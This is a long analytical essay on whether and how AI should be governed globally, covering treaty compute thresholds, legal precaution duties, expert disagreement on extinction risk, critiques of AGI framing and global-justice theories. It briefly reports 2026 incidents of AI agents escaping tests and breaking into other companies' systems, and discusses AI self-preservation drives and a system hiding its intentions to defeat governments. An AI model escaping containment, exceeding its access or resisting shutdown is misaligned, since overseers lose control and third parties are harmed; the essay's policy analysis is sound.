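The comparison with the prisoner's dilemma may be too pessimistic. A company that believes the race could kill its own staff and customers should prefer to slow down if it can be sure that its rivals will too. Game theorists call this an assurance game, and solving it takes trustworthy inspection more than punishment. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* suggests that a shared perception of threat may be enough to get the two countries to negotiate. It favours a proposed Global Compact on Extreme AI Risk, under which states would agree on definitions, minimum safeguards and a collective response, without heavy regulation.

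Companies sometimes hold back alone, at least for a while. OpenAI paused some of its training in July 2026, after its agents broke out of a test and into other companies' systems. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), a group of American state lawmakers calls on all frontier laboratories to go further and agree among themselves on a framework for pacing their work. The lawmakers say such coordination is probably the only thing that can prevent a catastrophe. A pact among companies would be quicker to reach than a treaty, but it would leave out any company that declined to join, and by the arithmetic above one such company can matter a great deal.

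### A legal duty to take precautions

Governments might already have a legal obligation to regulate AI that might cause extinction, even though nobody knows how likely that is. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, derive this obligation by combining two parts of international law. The first is the precautionary principle, familiar from environmental law, which holds that where harm may be irreversible, a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing prevention. They regard it as a general principle of international law that now extends to existential risks. The second is the right to life, which gives states a positive obligation to protect people from threats to their lives, as well as a duty not to kill them.

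This version needs much less agreement about the facts. The argument by Druzin and colleagues requires only that the risk is real and the harm irreversible, and they acknowledge that most experts who warn of an existential threat do not call it highly probable. They also identify a gap in current law, since neither the EU's AI Act nor the Council of Europe's AI convention deals specifically with extinction.

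The legal premises are easier to attack. Druzin and colleagues concede that lawyers still debate the exact scope of the precautionary principle. Precaution can also be a reason not to ban advanced AI, because a ban might cause irreversible losses if the technology would have stopped a pandemic. And a duty to regulate doesn't oblige a government to join a treaty, since it could pass a modest law at home and say that it had complied.

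Human rights law mostly obliges a state to protect people in its own territory or under its control, which would leave the clinic's patients with little claim against the United States. That limit doesn't matter when the risk is extinction, because the United States can't protect Americans from it without protecting everyone else. But a country with no AI developers has nothing dangerous to regulate, so all it can do is press other countries to cooperate. It could not easily take the United States or China to court, because neither accepts the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice.

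### What would trigger a treaty's limits, and what would end them

Most proposals for a treaty limit the computing used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. More training computing tends to produce a more capable model, and inspectors can track the hardware because it is a physical product with few suppliers. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, review the proposals made since 2023 and find thresholds ranging from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a ten-thousandfold difference. OpenAI's GPT-3 took roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train in 2020. The strictest proposal would cover models trained with far less computing than GPT-3, and the loosest matches the threshold for "systemic risk" in the EU's AI Act.

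Some of the proposals add higher thresholds. Only a joint international laboratory may build a model above the second threshold, and nobody may build one above the third. Scholefield and colleagues themselves recommend a single threshold, above which independent auditors would examine the model and the developer's security and management. A network of national AI safety institutes would have the authority to pause development if the risk was unacceptable.

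Any fixed computing threshold will go out of date, because better algorithms let developers do more with less computing. If the computing needed for a given ability halves every year, a model that takes 10^25 FLOP to train today will take 10^24 in a little over three years, and many more companies will be able to afford it. One draft treaty therefore has its members meet every year to review the threshold, and other researchers would revise it every few months.

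A more basic weakness of audits is that researchers do not know how to design tests that reliably show a model to be safe, as Scholefield and colleagues report. The outcome may then depend on who bears the burden of proof. If regulators have to show that a model is dangerous, most models will go ahead, but if developers have to show that theirs is safe, perhaps none will.

Other campaigners want to set the limit by capability or ban superintelligence altogether. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (September 2026) demanded a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, in particular recursive self-improvement. He wants every country to license AI systems before development as well as before release, and to shut companies out of its market if they can't meet basic safety requirements. Control over market access would give some power to countries that have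 many AI customers but no developers. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, wants governments to ban superintelligence without waiting for another warning. In 2025, campaigners gathered more than 50,000 signatures for a moratorium, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

Fewer people have worked out when such limits should end. Cass-Beggs and colleagues would lift the ban on the most dangerous systems once sufficient safety measures exist, which leaves open who decides what is sufficient. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked for guidance in treaties on nuclear, biological and naval weapons and on the environment. Those treaties mostly cover how a member may leave, and none includes a condition for ending the whole treaty because it has achieved its purpose.

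Finke assumes that China and the members of NATO have signed an agreement capping the computing power used to train AI, and compares several ways of relaxing the cap. A fixed expiry date is easy to verify, but developers who expected the cap to lapse would spend the last months preparing to scale up quickly. A council of experts could judge whether AI had become safe enough, but governments might disagree with the council, or with one another, about which dangers mattered. Finke recommends a fixed period during which a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing the cap. A member could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken so far. The notice period is short so that members can keep ahead of an outsider that starts building.

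An argument for the cap based on danger seems to require a condition for lifting it. If researchers learned how to control superintelligence and prevent its misuse, the reason for the cap would disappear, however AI was distributed by then. Scholefield and colleagues leave global inequality out of their review because the treaties they discuss do not directly apply to it.

### Why experts disagree about the danger

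*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey emailed to 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. About 10% (111 people) responded. About two-thirds of them were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. The survey defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

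Of those who answered, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Yet 43% also thought that people generally overstate such risks, and 42% thought AGI too far away to be worth worrying about. These answers are compatible, since people can overstate a risk that still deserves attention. Respondents were more divided over how advanced AI would behave. About half (51%) expected sufficiently advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and 35% thought that we could always just turn off an AI that behaved badly.

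Field found that the answers formed two clusters. People in the first see AI as a controllable tool, while people in the second see advanced AI as an agent that may become uncontrollable. Those in the first tend to believe that future systems will have no goals of their own, that an off switch will work and that warnings of catastrophe are exaggerated. The least worried respondents knew the least about safety research, and 63% of all respondents had either never heard of instrumental convergence or only heard of it.

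People who already fear AI are more likely to study the theory of how it might go wrong, so their fear may explain their familiarity with it, and the sceptics' doubts may not come from a lack of reading. Field's sample also included only about ten safety researchers at most, and most came from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge to which he belonged himself. Nine in ten of the people he approached did not reply, so the percentages are a poor guide to what AI experts in general believe. The clusters are more informative, because they show that the disagreement is about whether machines will have goals that they defend against us.

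### Whether AGI is near

In 2024 Coeckelbergh doubted that AGI would ever exist, and many others were skeptical too. Field cites earlier surveys in which the median expert expected human-level AI in about 2060, and only 27% of respondents to his own survey thought existing methods could produce AGI.

Much of the evidence since then has gone against them. In 2023 the best models correctly answered about a third of the PhD-level science questions mentioned earlier, and by July 2026 nearly all of them. Experts have also underestimated AI progress before. Bengio says that until ChatGPT appeared, most AI researchers, himself included, thought such abilities were decades away.

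Many people inside the industry expect much more soon. According to "Pacing the Frontier", the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, which Bengio thinks would lead quickly to superintelligence. In a comment that thezvi quotes, Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that many experts consider an intelligence explosion plausible within the next two years. The companies and their employees have a professional interest in AGI's success, so their expectations are weaker evidence than the test results.

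Even so, questions with known answers suit machines unusually well, and the UN panel still counted complex multi-step projects among the models' weaknesses. To meet Field's definition, a system would have to outdo the best scientists at research, which includes choosing the questions and noticing when an experiment has gone wrong. It is now reasonable to expect AGI within a few years, though this is not certain, and it has become very hard to defend the belief that it will never come.

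Bengio thinks the argument for preparing doesn't depend on AGI arriving soon. Treaties and regulators take years, sometimes decades, to set up, so a government that expects AGI in 2045 may still need to start now. A distant date weakens the case for an immediate cap on training much more than it weakens the case for building the means to impose one.

### Whether AGI would be lethal

A high score on a science test doesn't show whether a system would kill anyone. When AGI will arrive is also a separate question from how dangerous it would be. Someone could expect AGI within two years and think it no more dangerous than electricity, or think it a century away but lethal.

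Estimates of the danger differ widely. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, sees "about a 50% chance we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI, and he expects that nobody will be able to settle the question in time (Irving 2026, *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions Until It's Too Late*). Field cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99%, and LeCun, who puts it at effectively zero.

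A rough calculation shows that the overall risk depends much more on this second premise. Suppose that AGI, if it comes, has a 5% chance of killing everyone. The past two years might persuade a sceptic to raise the probability of AGI from 30% to 90%, which would raise the overall risk from 1.5% to 4.5%. If the probability of AGI instead stays at 90% and the chance that it kills everyone rises from 0.1% to Irving's 50%, the overall risk rises five-hundredfold, from 0.09% to 45%.

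The 2026 incidents in which AI agents escaped their tests are evidence that capable systems can pursue a goal by means their developers never intended, which counts against the view that AI will remain a mere tool. They are much weaker evidence that such a system could defeat every attempt to stop it. To kill everyone, a system would have to hide its intentions, survive without human help and overcome governments and armies, and no experiment could safely test whether it could do all of this.

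Bengio answers that with stakes this high, we should have very strong evidence before we conclude that there is nothing to worry about, and he argues that nobody has a method that demonstrably controls even current general-purpose systems. That is a good reason to fund safety research and build the capacity to slow down. It is less conclusive as a reason for a worldwide cap, because a cap also has serious drawbacks, and a government deciding whether to accept one needs some idea of whether the risk is closer to 0.1% or 50%.

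## The case against resting governance on AGI

Some critics think it would be a mistake for a government to build its AI policy around extinction risk when it can't tell whether that risk is closer to 0.1% or 50%. They go further than Coeckelbergh, who claimed only that the argument for global governance doesn't need AGI, and say that relying on AGI does damage. They argue that the concept is too confused to guide policy, shifts responsibility from companies to abstractions, gives power to the executives who issue the warnings, and distracts people from present harms. One of these charges can be true without the others, since even a clear concept could serve the interests of executives.

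### Whether AGI is an illusion

Milton Mueller of Georgia Tech, in *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), calls AGI "the illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance". *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin et al., 2025) points out that researchers contest both parts of the concept, intelligence and generality. *Most researchers do not believe AGI is imminent* (Tech Policy Press), by one of the same authors, adds that AGI is a thought exercise that draws policymakers away from better-defined goals they could reach soon.

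Companies can exploit the vagueness of the term "AGI". According to *The AGI Mythology*, a critical report by the American AI Now Institute, an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft treats AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profits. A company could meet that standard by selling enough subscriptions to a mediocre chatbot. If a treaty banned AGI without defining it, a developer could tell investors that it had nearly built AGI while telling inspectors that AGI was decades away.

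In *Artificial Intelligence*, the linguist Emily Bender (2026) goes further, arguing that even "artificial intelligence" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies, since people use it for programs that predict protein shapes, play chess, translate and match photographs. If such incoherence ruled out governing AGI, it would also rule out Coeckelbergh's framework for governing AI. Lawmakers can avoid the problem with both terms by naming the systems or uses they mean.

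Some proposals based on extinction risk already limit training compute or particular abilities, and nobody has to decide whether a machine is "generally intelligent" to apply such limits. The term "AGI" can also be vague and still refer to something real, just as some people are clearly bald even though no exact number of hairs separates them from everyone else.

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) found confusion in the academic literature too. For *AI going rogue?*, they reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that a considerable share tied loss of control to mental states such as consciousness or sentience, which nobody knows how to test for. That criticism of those papers is fair, but Bengio's argument needs only a system that pursues a goal and resists being switched off, whether or not it feels anything. The sample also excludes preprints, books and blogs,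 which they acknowledge dominate this debate.

Progress over the past two years has weakened the argument that AGI is an illusion. General ability was easier to dismiss as a marketing term before AI models could answer nearly all of the PhD-level science questions mentioned earlier. Butterick (2026), the author of *Big AI to humanity*, is a critic of the industry who represents plaintiffs in eight copyright cases over AI. He still complains that science-fiction scenarios don't point to realistic policies, but he accepts that AI systems are already hacking their way out of their containers.

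### Responsibility for present systems

AlgorithmWatch, a European non-profit that investigates automated decisions, makes the charge about responsibility in a position paper by Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*. They take long-term risks seriously but object to treating superintelligence as inevitable. They argue that once people accept this, they stop asking which systems they want, who should build them and under what constraints, and ask only how to align superintelligence with human values. The companies causing the problem are then seen as the ones solving it.

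The company whose chatbot misses dangerous infections in village clinics could fund excellent research on controlling superintelligence, and earn praise for responsibility, without ever publishing how the chatbot performs in the local language. Loi and colleagues point out that a company faces no near-term financial loss from a future risk, whereas liability for today's mistakes would reduce its profits.

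They also criticise longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate our decisions. If we multiply even a small chance of extinction by the number of people who might ever live, the result outweighs any present injustice. This calculation protects human rights poorly, because a right is supposed to hold even when violating it would produce a larger total benefit.

This objection doesn't apply to the version of the extinction-risk case that counts only people alive today. The other objection, that probabilities of extinction are personal judgements that look like measurements, applies to both versions.

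Warnings of catastrophe can also lead to more responsibility for companies. California's bill SB 1047, which the Center for AI Safety helped draft, would have required safety tests and made large developers legally liable for catastrophic harm. Bareis and colleagues dislike its "alarmist" framing, but critics of corporate evasion usually want liability rules. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024.

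AlgorithmWatch wants governance to start from rights and evidence about particular places rather than from AGI. It develops methods for assessing how a system affects fundamental rights, and investigates data centres and the working conditions of people who train AI. Before elections in Germany and Switzerland, it found that chatbot safeguards against misinformation did not properly recognise and protect regional candidates. A global test for superintelligence would probably miss such a fault, but a study of regional elections wouldn't show whether a new model could escape its developer's control.

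### Who gains from the warnings

Coeckelbergh distrusts executives like Sam Altman because they warn about the technology they build and then offer the remedy, a double role he considers undemocratic. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025) argues that by putting a hypothetical catastrophe at the centre of debate, the people who build AI have made themselves humanity's "reluctant guardians", a role that conveniently requires huge investment, little regulation and decisions by a few people.

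A related worry is regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. Executives warn that their technology is extremely dangerous, and governments turn to the people who understand it best, who then help write rules that suit their own companies. If complying with a licence cost $20 million a year, a company with revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.1% of it on compliance, while a start-up with revenue of $20 million would spend all of it. A rule that applies only above a high computing threshold would spare the start-up, though the large companies might still shape any tests the rule requires.

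The AI Now Institute worries instead that AGI gives governments "an excuse to sit on their hands". A government that believes AGI is inevitable and that China may get there first will want to help its own companies rather than restrain them. Regulatory capture would lead to strict rules that favour big companies, while a race with China would lead to hardly any rules. Both can happen, in different countries or at different times, but a critic who counts every outcome as confirmation cannot find out if the charge is wrong.

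Critics also sometimes lump together people who want opposite things. Bareis and colleagues write that the investor Marc Andreessen's ties to Vice President Vance helped bring existential risk into American policymaking. But Andreessen is one of the best-known opponents of warnings about existential risk, and AlgorithmWatch cites his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" as an example of accelerationist rhetoric.

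A self-serving warning can still be true. If executives would be equally likely to warn of extinction whether or not the danger were real, their warning is not evidence either way, but if they are somewhat more likely to warn when it is real, the warning is weak evidence of danger. Suppose someone puts the chance of a serious danger at 10%, and thinks executives would warn of it 90% of the time if it were real and 60% of the time if it were not. After hearing the warning, that person should raise the chance to about 14%. The executives' motive is a reason to give their testimony less weight, but it has no bearing on the arguments of Bengio or anyone else without a product to sell.

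Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, add that industries usually play down the dangers of their products, as tobacco and energy companies did. They also mention whistleblowers who told an American regulator that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop staff from reporting safety risks. A company that wanted to spread fear for its own benefit would have little reason to silence employees who were afraid. One of the paper's seven co-authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk and so also has an interest in the question.

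AI companies also resist binding rules, as OpenAI did over parts of the EU's AI Act. This counts against the simple claim that they invented the danger because they want regulation. They may still welcome regulation in general, especially of systems that don't exist yet, while opposing particular rules that would cost them money. Their response to a specific bill is therefore better evidence of their motives than their statements about extinction.

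AI's progress in 2026 has weakened the criticism about power much less than the criticism that AGI is an illusion. If AI is as capable as the companies say, who controls it matters more, and five American companies own most of the computing power. Dismissing AGI may even help these companies. Kagan-Kans (2026), in *The left is missing out on AI*, argues that the political left has mocked and ignored advanced AI and so let others decide what to do about it.

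But concentrated power is a better reason to keep executives off a global institution's board and pay for independent evaluators than to do without the institution. The institution would need the same precautions if the case for it rested on justice. A fund for poorer countries could easily end up buying AI subscriptions from the largest American companies, and clinics there would still depend on a supplier they couldn't influence.

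### An experiment on distraction

In 2023 an editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday. It concluded, "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive." *Big bang, low bar* quotes this passage in order to answer it. The editorial's charge assumes that attention is limited, so that worrying about extinction leaves people less worried about bias or lost jobs.

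Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this on 10,800 people in three online experiments between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Participants were assigned to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short opening texts on a single topic, which was AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ only in topic.

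Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how great their impact would be. The table shows the effects of reading about existential risk. The p-values are adjusted for the number of hypotheses tested, and a small p-value means that chance is an unlikely explanation.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p |
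|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
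| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people think AI somewhat more capable of causing a catastrophe. Most ratings of immediate harm rose slightly, whereas they should have fallen if the headlines had distracted people from those harms. The exception was a drop of 0.42 points in the second study, which narrowly missed statistical significance at the 0.05 level and did not recur in the larger third study. The third study's figures imply a margin of error from about −0.2 to +0.4, so they are consistent with a small distracting effect but not a large one. In every group, participants thought AI more likely to cause immediate harm than existential harm.

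Hoes states the result more cautiously than the paper's title does. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, she says that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present problems. Five headlines are also much less exposure than years of news coverage, and nobody in the sample lived in a poor country.

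A more serious limit is that participants rating risks don't have to choose between them. They can give every risk a ten, but a parliament has limited days for debate, and a foundation that spends a million dollars on one problem can't spend it on another. A minister may also hear mostly from one group of experts, whatever the public thinks. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point, that the experiments don't establish what happens to institutions' agendas, funding, expertise and regulatory attention.

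### The agendas of governments and funders

The evidence on whether governments have neglected present harms is mixed, partly because people read the same documents differently. Swoboda and colleagues cite President Biden's 2023 executive order as proof that politicians had not forgotten these harms, since it dealt with bias, fraud and job displacement. O'Sullivan agrees that it did, but says its strongest obligations fell on developers of very large models. He adds that Britain set up a taskforce, now the AI Security Institute, whose mandate centres on extreme risks. The evidence favours Swoboda and colleagues if one counts the topics covered, and O'Sullivan if one compares duties and staff.

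In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed one on catastrophic risk, partly because it overlooked smaller models that might do as much harm. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a House of Lords committee in Britain called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers.

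*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) provides the broadest evidence, from a study of 684 American federal documents from January 2020 to January 2026. The documents address security, robustness and governance more often than most socioeconomic and environmental risks, though usually in little detail. Many of the harms that the justice case stresses therefore get less attention, but so do most "emerging" risks. The study doesn't show what caused this pattern, and governments cared about security long before they heard of AGI.

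AlgorithmWatch points to Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has given $336 million to AI safety research. The foundation has roots in effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good. In 2022, one of its fellowships placed an adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. The placement shows access, but not that Heinrich neglected anything as a result. Showing that the grants displaced other work would require knowing where the money would otherwise have gone. Some of it might have gone to malaria nets and none to research on biased algorithms. Swoboda and colleagues cite evidence from 2023 that organisations working on AI ethics continued to attract funding.

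Woollaston (2026), in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, reports that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to "societal resilience in the age of AI", about 74 times as much as Open Philanthropy's grants. Resilience covers present harms as well as future ones, so the commitment is poor evidence of distraction. It is better evidence for the charge about power, because a charity tied to a leading developer will help decide which problems get priority.

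Swoboda and colleagues concede that there may be some trade-offs, and that the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023 emphasised existential risk. They find this natural for an international meeting, just as a climate summit concentrates on global warming. But that means distraction is most likely in international forums, which are the ones that matter for global governance. At the UN's Dialogue in 2026, however, governments ranked capacity-building first. Talk of extinction therefore does not always crowd out attention to present harms. It is plausible that it sometimes does so in particular institutions, but this has hardly been tested.

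### Transformative AI without superintelligence

Someone can reject AGI as a basis for policy and still expect AI to change a great deal. *AI as Normal Technology* (Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society, rather than to a separate species. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan build on that view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), as they launch the research organisation STABL.

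Kapoor and colleagues sort opinions by whether people take seriously AI's potential to transform society, and whether they take seriously the obstacles that slow its effects. Many AI executives take the potential seriously but not the obstacles, which they expect superintelligence to remove. Some of the industry's fiercest critics share this view, and want above all to slow the technology down. Other people see the obstacles clearly but want to preserve existing institutions as they are. Kapoor and colleagues take both the potential and the obstacles seriously.

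Their example is medicine. An enthusiast may expect superintelligence to cure nearly every disease soon, and a sceptic may reply that clinical trials will still take years. They agree with the sceptic but ask how to make trials faster, perhaps by running some tests in computer simulations, and how drug regulators would have to change. More generally, they want institutions to reform themselves, to measure AI's actual benefits and harms, and to prepare for disruption at work. Because they expect highly capable models to remain widely available, they want society to become better at withstanding failures and attacks, rather than relying on keeping AI out of the wrong hands or on making every model safe. They call this kind of defence the most neglected.

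They accept that AI might automate AI research, and plan to test for it regularly with long, open-ended projects, because most current tests use tasks with easily checked answers. In their first results, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers AI agents produced.

This position doesn't assume superintelligence, but it does assume that people and organisations will continue to determine how quickly AI affects the world. That forecast is more convincing for benefits than for harms. A hospital needs approval before it lets AI prescribe drugs, but a criminal can use AI to attack the hospital without approval, and an agent that escapes from a test can act without any organisation adopting it. Resilience is a good response to criminal attacks, but it would help little against a system that could defeat every defence. Anyone who thinks such a system is likely will still want limits on development.

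The middle view also does not settle how much of this work has to be global. Countries could usefully share warnings about attacks, and the country with the village clinics would need help to pay for its defences. But governments can mostly reform drug trials, back up hospital records and retrain workers at home.

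## The case that neither set of reasons justifies global governance

If governments can do most of the adapting to AI at home, they may not need global institutions for the rest. Some philosophers deny that countries owe one another equality. If they are right, the distributive half of Coeckelbergh's argument fails. Other critics accept that countries have such duties but distrust any global authority set up to carry them out.

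### Nagel and Rawls on duties to foreigners

The best-known statist argument is in *The Problem of Global Justice* (2005), by the American philosopher Thomas Nagel. A state forces its own citizens, and almost nobody else, to live under its laws on property, tax and inheritance. It does so in their name, so they are both subjects of those laws and, at least in theory, their joint authors. Nagel argues that they can therefore demand a justification for the inequalities the laws produce. If two equally talented children in one country have very different prospects because of the families they were born into, laws that both must uphold helped to cause the difference. No common authority makes laws in the name of both a Kenyan child and a Canadian child, so on Nagel's view the inequality between them, however arbitrary, needs no such justification.

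Nagel still thinks we must respect foreigners' basic rights and relieve extreme need, such as starvation. He accepts that states cooperate through bodies like the World Trade Organization, but he regards these as bargains between governments, which create no duty of equality between their citizens. A treaty body that inspected data centres would presumably be another such bargain.

John Rawls reached a similarly limited conclusion with a different argument. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999) he argued that well-off peoples have a duty to assist "burdened societies", which lack the resources, skills or political traditions to run just or decent institutions. The duty ends once a society can manage its own affairs. Rawls imagined two countries that start out equally rich. One industrialises, while the other prefers a more leisurely life, and decades later the first is twice as wealthy. He saw no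 reason to tax the first for the benefit of the second. His reasoning would also apply to a country that could have invested in computing power but spent the money on something else, though many poor countries never had that choice.

Neither philosopher opposes global governance as such. Rawls, for instance, expected peoples to set up cooperative organisations for trade and lending. Their arguments count only against the claim that such institutions must aim at equality.

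### The cosmopolitan replies

In his earlier theory of justice within a society, Rawls argued that economic inequalities are just only if they work to the greatest benefit of the worst-off members. He justified this rule, the difference principle, on the grounds that members of a society cooperate and need fair terms for sharing what they produce. In *Political Theory and International Relations* (1979), Charles Beitz replied that trade and investment make the whole world a scheme of cooperation, so the principle should apply to everyone. AI fits this description well, since a single model may depend on chips from Taiwan, engineers in California, data labellers in Kenya and text from nearly everywhere.

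A statist can answer that people don't owe each other equal incomes just because they trade. The argument from cooperation also implies that the countries contributing least to the AI supply chain, often the poorest, have the weakest claim. Beitz later stopped relying on that argument and appealed instead to the equal moral standing of persons, whether or not they cooperate. That version covers everyone, but the statist has to accept a stronger premise.

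In *World Poverty and Human Rights* (2002), Thomas Pogge tried to make his argument without relying on any duty of equality. He argued that rich countries violate even the duty not to harm, because they impose global rules on trade, patents and natural resources that foreseeably keep people in severe poverty when other feasible rules would not. They therefore owe the poor reform and compensation, not just charity. Export controls may be the clearest example of such rules in AI. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that limited how many advanced chips most countries could import, and the Trump administration rescinded it that May. Foreign governments had no vote on either decision. But to use Pogge's argument, a critic would have to show that such controls cause severe deprivation, which would be much harder to show for a shortage of AI chips than for a shortage of food.

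Joshua Cohen and Charles Sabel take a position between requiring equality and requiring only relief in *Extra Rempublicam Nulla Justitia?* (2006), a reply to Nagel. They argue that when an international body makes rules that people cannot realistically escape, it must consider their interests and answer to them, even if it need not make them equal. This is close to what Coeckelbergh calls inclusion.

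### The village clinics under each theory

The country with the village clinics shows how much these theories differ. Suppose that nurses working without a chatbot miss 200 of every 1,000 patients with the dangerous infection, and that the chatbot misses only 50 in English. If it misses 300 in the national language, nurses who rely on it send home 100 patients they would otherwise have caught. Every theory here condemns that because it plainly harms patients.

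But suppose the chatbot misses 150. Then it saves patients in the villages, though it still misses three times as many as it would in English. The country is better off with it, and the theories differ on what outsiders owe.

| View | What outsiders owe the country | When the duty ends |
|---|---|---|
| Nagel | Relief of extreme need, perhaps through more doctors instead of a better chatbot | When the need is no longer extreme |
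| Rawls | Help in building a competent health service and regulator | When the country can run decent institutions itself |
| Pogge | Reform of any global rules that cause severe deprivation, and compensation for it | When the rules no longer cause it |
| Beitz | Whatever global arrangement does most for the worst-off people | Never, since the principle applies permanently |

None of the four requires strictly equal shares of AI. A country of six million has 0.075% of the world's people, so an equal share would be 750 of every million advanced chips. Even under Beitz's principle, the United States could keep those chips if concentrating them in large data centres gave the villagers better medicine than any other arrangement.

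If Nagel or Rawls is right, the justice case is narrower. Rich countries would still have to stop harming the clinics' patients and help with the most basic needs, and on Rawls's view they would also have to help build the regulator. But they wouldn't have to close the remaining gap between a good chatbot and an excellent one.

### Whether justice needs shared institutions

A duty of justice does not by itself justify a global institution, because governments might fulfil it in other ways. One way is American law that protects patients abroad. Another is for a single donor to pay for training data in a country's national language. Twenty neighbouring countries of six million people each could also form a market of 120 million and demand tests together, as EU members do. The African Union adopted a continental AI strategy in 2024, and a regional regulator could build on it without waiting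 for the United States or China to agree.

These alternatives have weaknesses. Donors can change their minds, as the United States did in 2025 when it dismantled its aid agency, USAID. When many rich countries share a duty, each can wait for the others to pay, and a global fund with fixed contributions would make that harder. But governments that break promises to individual countries may also stop paying into a fund. These weaknesses are a reason to think shared institutions would work better than the alternatives, but they don't show that nothing else could work.

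On Nagel's view, equality becomes a duty only when people share a coercive authority, so a rich country can avoid the duty by keeping global institutions weak. Nagel recognised this and thought that powerful, unjust global institutions would probably come first and demands for fairness would follow. If so, a body that governs AI mainly in the interests of the powerful might be the first step towards a just one, though the people it governs in the meantime would have little reason to welcome it.

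Neither foreign law nor aid, however, gives the patients a say.

### Who should have a say

According to the all-affected principle, those affected by a decision should have a say in it. The principle supports the villagers' claim to a say in the company's choice of training data. It also supports an objection to global governance, since most international bodies give ordinary people hardly any influence.

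Eva Erman and Markus Furendal develop the objection in *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance* (2022), arguing that people too often judge AI governance by its results alone and neglect how it reaches decisions. They hold that global AI governance needs at least a democratic minimum to be legitimate, and that much of what exists lacks it. An inspectorate that made AI safer would still be illegitimate by this standard if the people under its authority had no part in shaping it.

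The principle is hard to apply. A frontier model may affect almost everyone, so almost everyone would have a claim to a say in its release. The philosopher Robert Goodin pointed out in 2007 that we also can't tell who is affected by a decision until we know which options are being considered, and that choosing those options also affects people. He concluded that the principle, taken seriously, leads towards giving everyone everywhere a vote on everything.

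Some philosophers prefer the all-subjected principle, which gives a say only to people the rules bind. The villagers have no claim on Congress under this principle, because American law doesn't govern them, but they would gain a claim on a global body whose rules bound their country. The two principles therefore differ on whether the villagers are wronged today.

Global governance would also need a rule for counting votes. If each state had one vote, as in the UN General Assembly, a citizen of Saint Kitts and Nevis, which has about 47,000 people, would have roughly 30,000 times the weight of a citizen of India. Votes in proportion to population would give India and China together more than a third of the total, and votes in proportion to computing power would probably give the United States a majority. Many of the governments casting these votes would not have been freely elected.

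Defenders of global governance can reply that the present arrangement is no more democratic, since nobody in the villages elected the company. Even a body that represents the villagers badly might give them more influence than they have now. This is a good defense of a forum or a fund, but a weaker defense of a body that could halt a training run or close a market, because the more an institution can force people to do, the stronger its claim to represent them has to be.

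### Differences in values

Supporters of global rules usually appeal to human rights, but Coeckelbergh accepted in his 2025 paper that this doesn't settle which values the rules should express. Western countries have often shaped the human rights agenda, and some cultures give the community more weight than individual rights such as privacy. Global rules may therefore look like a form of colonialism, and governments that see them that way may block their enforcement. Appealing to more abstract values doesn't necessarily help, since people have invoked human dignity both to defend and to oppose robots that care for the elderly.

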